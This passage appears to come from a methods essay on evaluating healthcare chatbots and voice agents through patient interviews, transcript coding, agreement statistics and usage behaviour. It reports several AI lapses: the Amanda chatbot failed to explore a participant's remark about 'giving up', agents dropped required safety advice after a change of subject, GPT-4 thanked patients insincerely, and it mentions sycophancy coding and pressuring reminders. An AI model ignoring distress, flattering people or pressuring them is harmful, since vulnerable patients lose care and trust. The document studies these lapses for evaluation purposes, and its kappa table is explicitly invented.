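In interviews, patients linked these differences to how thorough and sincere the chatbot seemed. One told GPT-4 that her mother had several allergies and was surprised that it didn't ask which ones. Others found its constant thanks tiresome or fake. One patient objected to being thanked for honesty: "Am I hiding that I'm an alcoholic?"

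The clinicians expressed compassion about twice as often as GPT-4, yet GPT-4's patients complained more often about an unnaturally human tone. Expressing more sympathy is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Patients may have been reacting to repetition, because GPT-4 thanked or acknowledged them about 13 times per conversation. Dislike of AI doesn't easily explain the difference, since both groups thought they were talking to software.

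Patients can be as polite in interviews as in surveys, particularly when a member of the study team asks the questions, as happened with AMIE. Their criticism is therefore more informative than their praise, but it comes only from people who took part. In the Toronto study, only about 13% of the patients seen on each shift enrolled. The most common reason for not enrolling was feeling too ill to give the study the time. Of the 33 participants, 27 described their technology skills as above average.

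Interviews can also reveal lukewarm opinions. In *Exploring Patients' Perceptions of an Advance Care Planning Intervention*, Shiozawa, Morton and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 of the 70 participants who had the nurse-led ED GOAL conversation, or in two cases someone speaking for them. Patients who already had clear goals for their care found it less useful but harmless. Such a patient could honestly rate the conversation acceptable on a survey, and a researcher might mistake that for enthusiasm.

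### How to code a transcript

To code conversations, researchers first define each behaviour specifically enough for two people to apply the definition in the same way, then count how often it occurs. In *Evaluating user experiences with an AI chatbot for health-related social needs*, Sezgin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) coded what 128 caregivers typed to a chatbot that finds local services. For the code "personal background", coders marked 1 if the user mentioned their circumstances ("I just moved") and 0 if not.

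A code for ignored emotion could be defined as "The patient mentions a worry or distress, and the agent's next turn neither acknowledges it nor asks about it." If Mrs Marsh says she is frightened for her husband and the tablet replies, "Do you drink alcohol?", both coders should mark the behaviour as present. If the tablet replies, "Thank you. Do you drink alcohol?", they may disagree, so the definition also needs a rule about whether a bare "thank you" counts as acknowledgement.

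Two coders then read the same transcripts separately. Here are invented results for 100 conversations:

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Coder A: absent | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Each coder marked 20% of the conversations, so Cohen's kappa, the agreement score that corrects for chance, works out as follows:

observed agreement = (15 + 75) / 100 = 0.90

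chance agreement = 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.68

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Many researchers would call this substantial agreement. If the behaviour were rarer, both coders might mark it in one conversation, each might mark it in five that the other did not, and neither might mark it in the remaining 89. They would still agree on 90% of conversations, but kappa would fall to 0.11.

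Serious disrespect is probably rare in most chatbots, so studies of it will often find a low kappa even when raters almost always agree. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of raters gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure of conversation quality, but kappa was −0.01 because nearly all the scores were high. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports a similar pattern for misunderstandings that the agent failed to correct.

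Some researchers therefore also report PABAK, which for a yes-or-no code is twice the observed agreement minus one. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) used it for spoken conversations that a researcher and a language model had both coded for persuasion and sycophancy. The two coders agreed on sycophancy 94.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64 and a PABAK of 0.90.

PABAK is the wrong statistic for judging whether coders agree about rare disrespect. It is 0.80 in both invented examples, although in the second the coders agreed on only one of the 11 conversations that either of them had marked. The low kappa in that example correctly reflects this poor agreement. A hospital should calculate how often the coders agreed on the conversations that at least one of them marked, and have a third person read the disputed ones.

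### What coders can miss

High agreement between coders doesn't show that their categories capture what patients felt. The two coders in the Toronto study reached a kappa of 0.83 when they sorted the chatbots' remarks, using a scheme that classified "Thank you for your honesty" as empathy. The patient who objected to that phrase thought it implied they had something to hide. Researchers could catch such cases by asking some patients to read their own transcripts and mark anything that bothered them.

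The number of follow-up questions also depends on how they are defined. Li and colleagues report 1.3 per GPT-4 conversation under the scheme in the table above, but only 0.4 under another scheme that matched each question to the script. Anyone comparing chatbots from different studies would have to check that the studies used the same definition.

Some aspects of empathy are much harder to code than others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 depending on the aspect. Experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers or language models did. A study that uses a language model to code transcripts should therefore compare the model's codes with experts' codes separately for each behaviour.

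Written transcripts also leave out tone. *An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (2025) describes a clinician whom a human coder rated as rushed, which the software missed because it had only the words. In *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a person who tested an AI phone interviewer complained that it said "you can take your temperature now" in a "juvenile or condescending tone". That sentence looks polite in writing. For a voice agent such as ED GOAL-AI, coders need the recording, and bedside staff can note what it doesn't capture, such as tears.

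### What real conversations have shown

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* comes closest to a count of ignored emotion. Its researchers coded every conversation that trial participants had with Amanda, which gives relationship advice. A second person coded a third of the conversations, with an overall kappa of 0.868. Coders and users both rated the conversations highly. But coders found three possible safety concerns, and Amanda explored only one. It did not explore the concern raised by a participant who said they "feel like just giving up". Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a chatbot with very good average ratings can have a serious lapse.

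Interruptions are easier to define. Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *When Patients Cut In*, reviewed 35 real calls in which a voice agent checked on patients after cataract surgery. In 20 of them, the patient and agent talked over each other during an important part of the call. The team classified 27 of these overlaps:

- In 17, the patient replied after the agent had finished one part of a longer turn.
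- In seven, the patient had guessed the rest and answered early.
- In three, the patient cut in to redirect or correct the agent.

Most of these patients were therefore cooperating, so frequent interruptions do not by themselves indicate annoyance. Interruptions by the agent would be a more direct sign of disrespect, but the study concerned interruptions by patients.

How the agent responds to a change of subject also matters for safety. The team simulated patients who changed the subject while the agent was answering a question about sensitivity to light. None of the four language models gave all the required advice in any of its 30 trials. In one example, the agent answered the new question and never returned to its advice about when to seek help. A patient could well find that helpful, and a coder looking only for disrespect would find nothing wrong.

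In *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent*, Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026) used a different method, conversation analysis, which treats each reply as evidence of how the speaker understood the previous turn. They studied Dora, another agent that phones patients after cataract surgery. When an early version asked patients how they were feeling, they typically paused for a second or more and said "good". With a later version, some said "very well thank you", and one asked Dora how it was.

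Hazel and colleagues think these patients had begun to treat the call as a social exchange. That is plausible, but the researchers deliberately gave no counts, and the developers had changed Dora's voice, speed, wording and language model together. The recordings included testers as well as patients, and several of the researchers work for Dora's developer. The three later extracts that include patients' pauses show gaps of 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, so the pauses did not clearly shorten. People also say "thank you" from habit, so saying it doesn't prove that a patient felt respected.

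Transcripts are more useful when combined with interviews. Liu, Calle and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot*, analysed counselling sessions with 29 smokers and interviewed 25 of them. In the transcripts, the chatbot used techniques that counsellors learn: it referred back to what people had told it, restated their points and invited them to say more. In the interviews, people valued its non-judgemental manner, but there was also criticism that it was too focused on its goal, which might not have been clear from the transcripts alone.

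### Hanging up, refusing and coming back

Behaviour has the advantage that patients don't have to criticize anyone. It is also ambiguous:

| What the patient does | Obvious interpretation | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves early | Felt hurried or talked down to | Had what they needed, felt ill, lost the connection |
| Refuses to start | Objects to talking to a machine | Is too ill or busy, or suspects a nuisance call |
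| Asks for a human | Felt ignored or misunderstood | Has a problem that only staff can solve |
| Comes back | Liked the conversation | Has no other quick way to get help |

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes AI phone calls to 11,000 patients whose mammograms were normal. The system reached 5,019 patients, and 2,734 stayed for the full conversation. Satisfaction averaged more than 9 out of 10. If only people who stayed to the end gave ratings, that score describes at most a quarter of the patients called. The 2,285 who left early may have resented getting medical news from a machine, or they may have hung up happily once they heard the result was normal. Knowing when each patient hung up would help distinguish these explanations.

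Immediate hang-ups are harder to interpret. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), which tested an AI interviewer on the general public, 29 of the 70 people who answered the phone hung up during the introduction. *Effectiveness of conversational script optimization by intelligent consultation robots* reports that about 12% of calls to a vaccination clinic's robot also ended immediately, and suggests that these callers may have been nuisance callers or people who didn't want to talk to a robot. The clinic's system could not record calls after it transferred them to staff, so the researchers could not study what patients wanted from a human. Recording the first minute after a transfer, with consent, would fill much of this gap.

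Refusal rates depend heavily on what patients would get instead. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* also reports that fewer than 3% of patients refused to deal with an AI agent that answered calls for an American group of primary care practices. The call centres had previously been so short of staff that they covered only half the practices, and patients had waited a long time. At the French insurer Alan, where patients could choose to wait for a doctor, 17% declined the AI assistant. The lower American refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the American system was more respectful.

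Continued use can be just as hard to interpret. In the trial *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, completion fell from 75.6% at the first contact to 47.4% at the seventh. Patients may have grown tired of the calls or no longer needed them, but the researchers had also replaced many calls with surveys by then. Patients said 88.4% of the contacts they completed were useful, but this figure leaves out the ones they skipped. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management*, patients compared AI calls to "talking to a friend", but said they sometimes had to choose a preset answer that didn't fit, a possible source of frustration.

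A patient doing what a chatbot asks does not prove that the chatbot was respectful. The project page for Asa reports a 160% rise in patients' booking rate, but a patient may book because the message was helpful or because she felt pressured. A hospital that judged its wording only by bookings could therefore choose the pushiest version.

Random assignment makes behaviour much easier to interpret, because patients in both arms have the same outside reasons to stop. In Google's visit-preparation trial, similar shares of conversations ended early in each arm, which is therefore more informative than one chatbot's completion rate. Researchers can also follow people after the conversation. *Identifying Staff Behaviors and Client Outcomes of High-Performing Staff* did this for human staff on an American hotline for homeless veterans. Researchers who coded 60 calls blind found the top-rated staff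 more tactful and less forceful than average staff. People who spoke to the top-rated staff went on to use more health care, while callers to average staff did not. The top-rated staff also gathered information more thoroughly, so tact may not have been the cause. A similar study of Asa could test whether people who got a gentler message were more likely to attend their screening.

### Differences between groups

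In *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities*, an AI agent phoned patients to offer a home test for bowel cancer. Among Spanish speakers, 18.2% opted in, compared with 7.1% of English speakers, and their calls averaged six minutes rather than four. Spanish speakers may have appreciated a call in their own language, but they may also have been offered a test less often before. The longer calls could reflect either interest or difficulty in being understood.

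The atrial fibrillation trial found no differences by age, gender, ethnicity or education in who completed at least four of the seven contacts. With 82 participants, it could have missed all but large differences.

In the Asa study, the pressure to reply quickly felt unfair to patients with mental health problems, neurodivergent conditions or demanding caring duties. They may take days to answer a message for reasons unrelated to screening. If the software treats their silence as forgetfulness, it will send another reminder, which many patients found intrusive.
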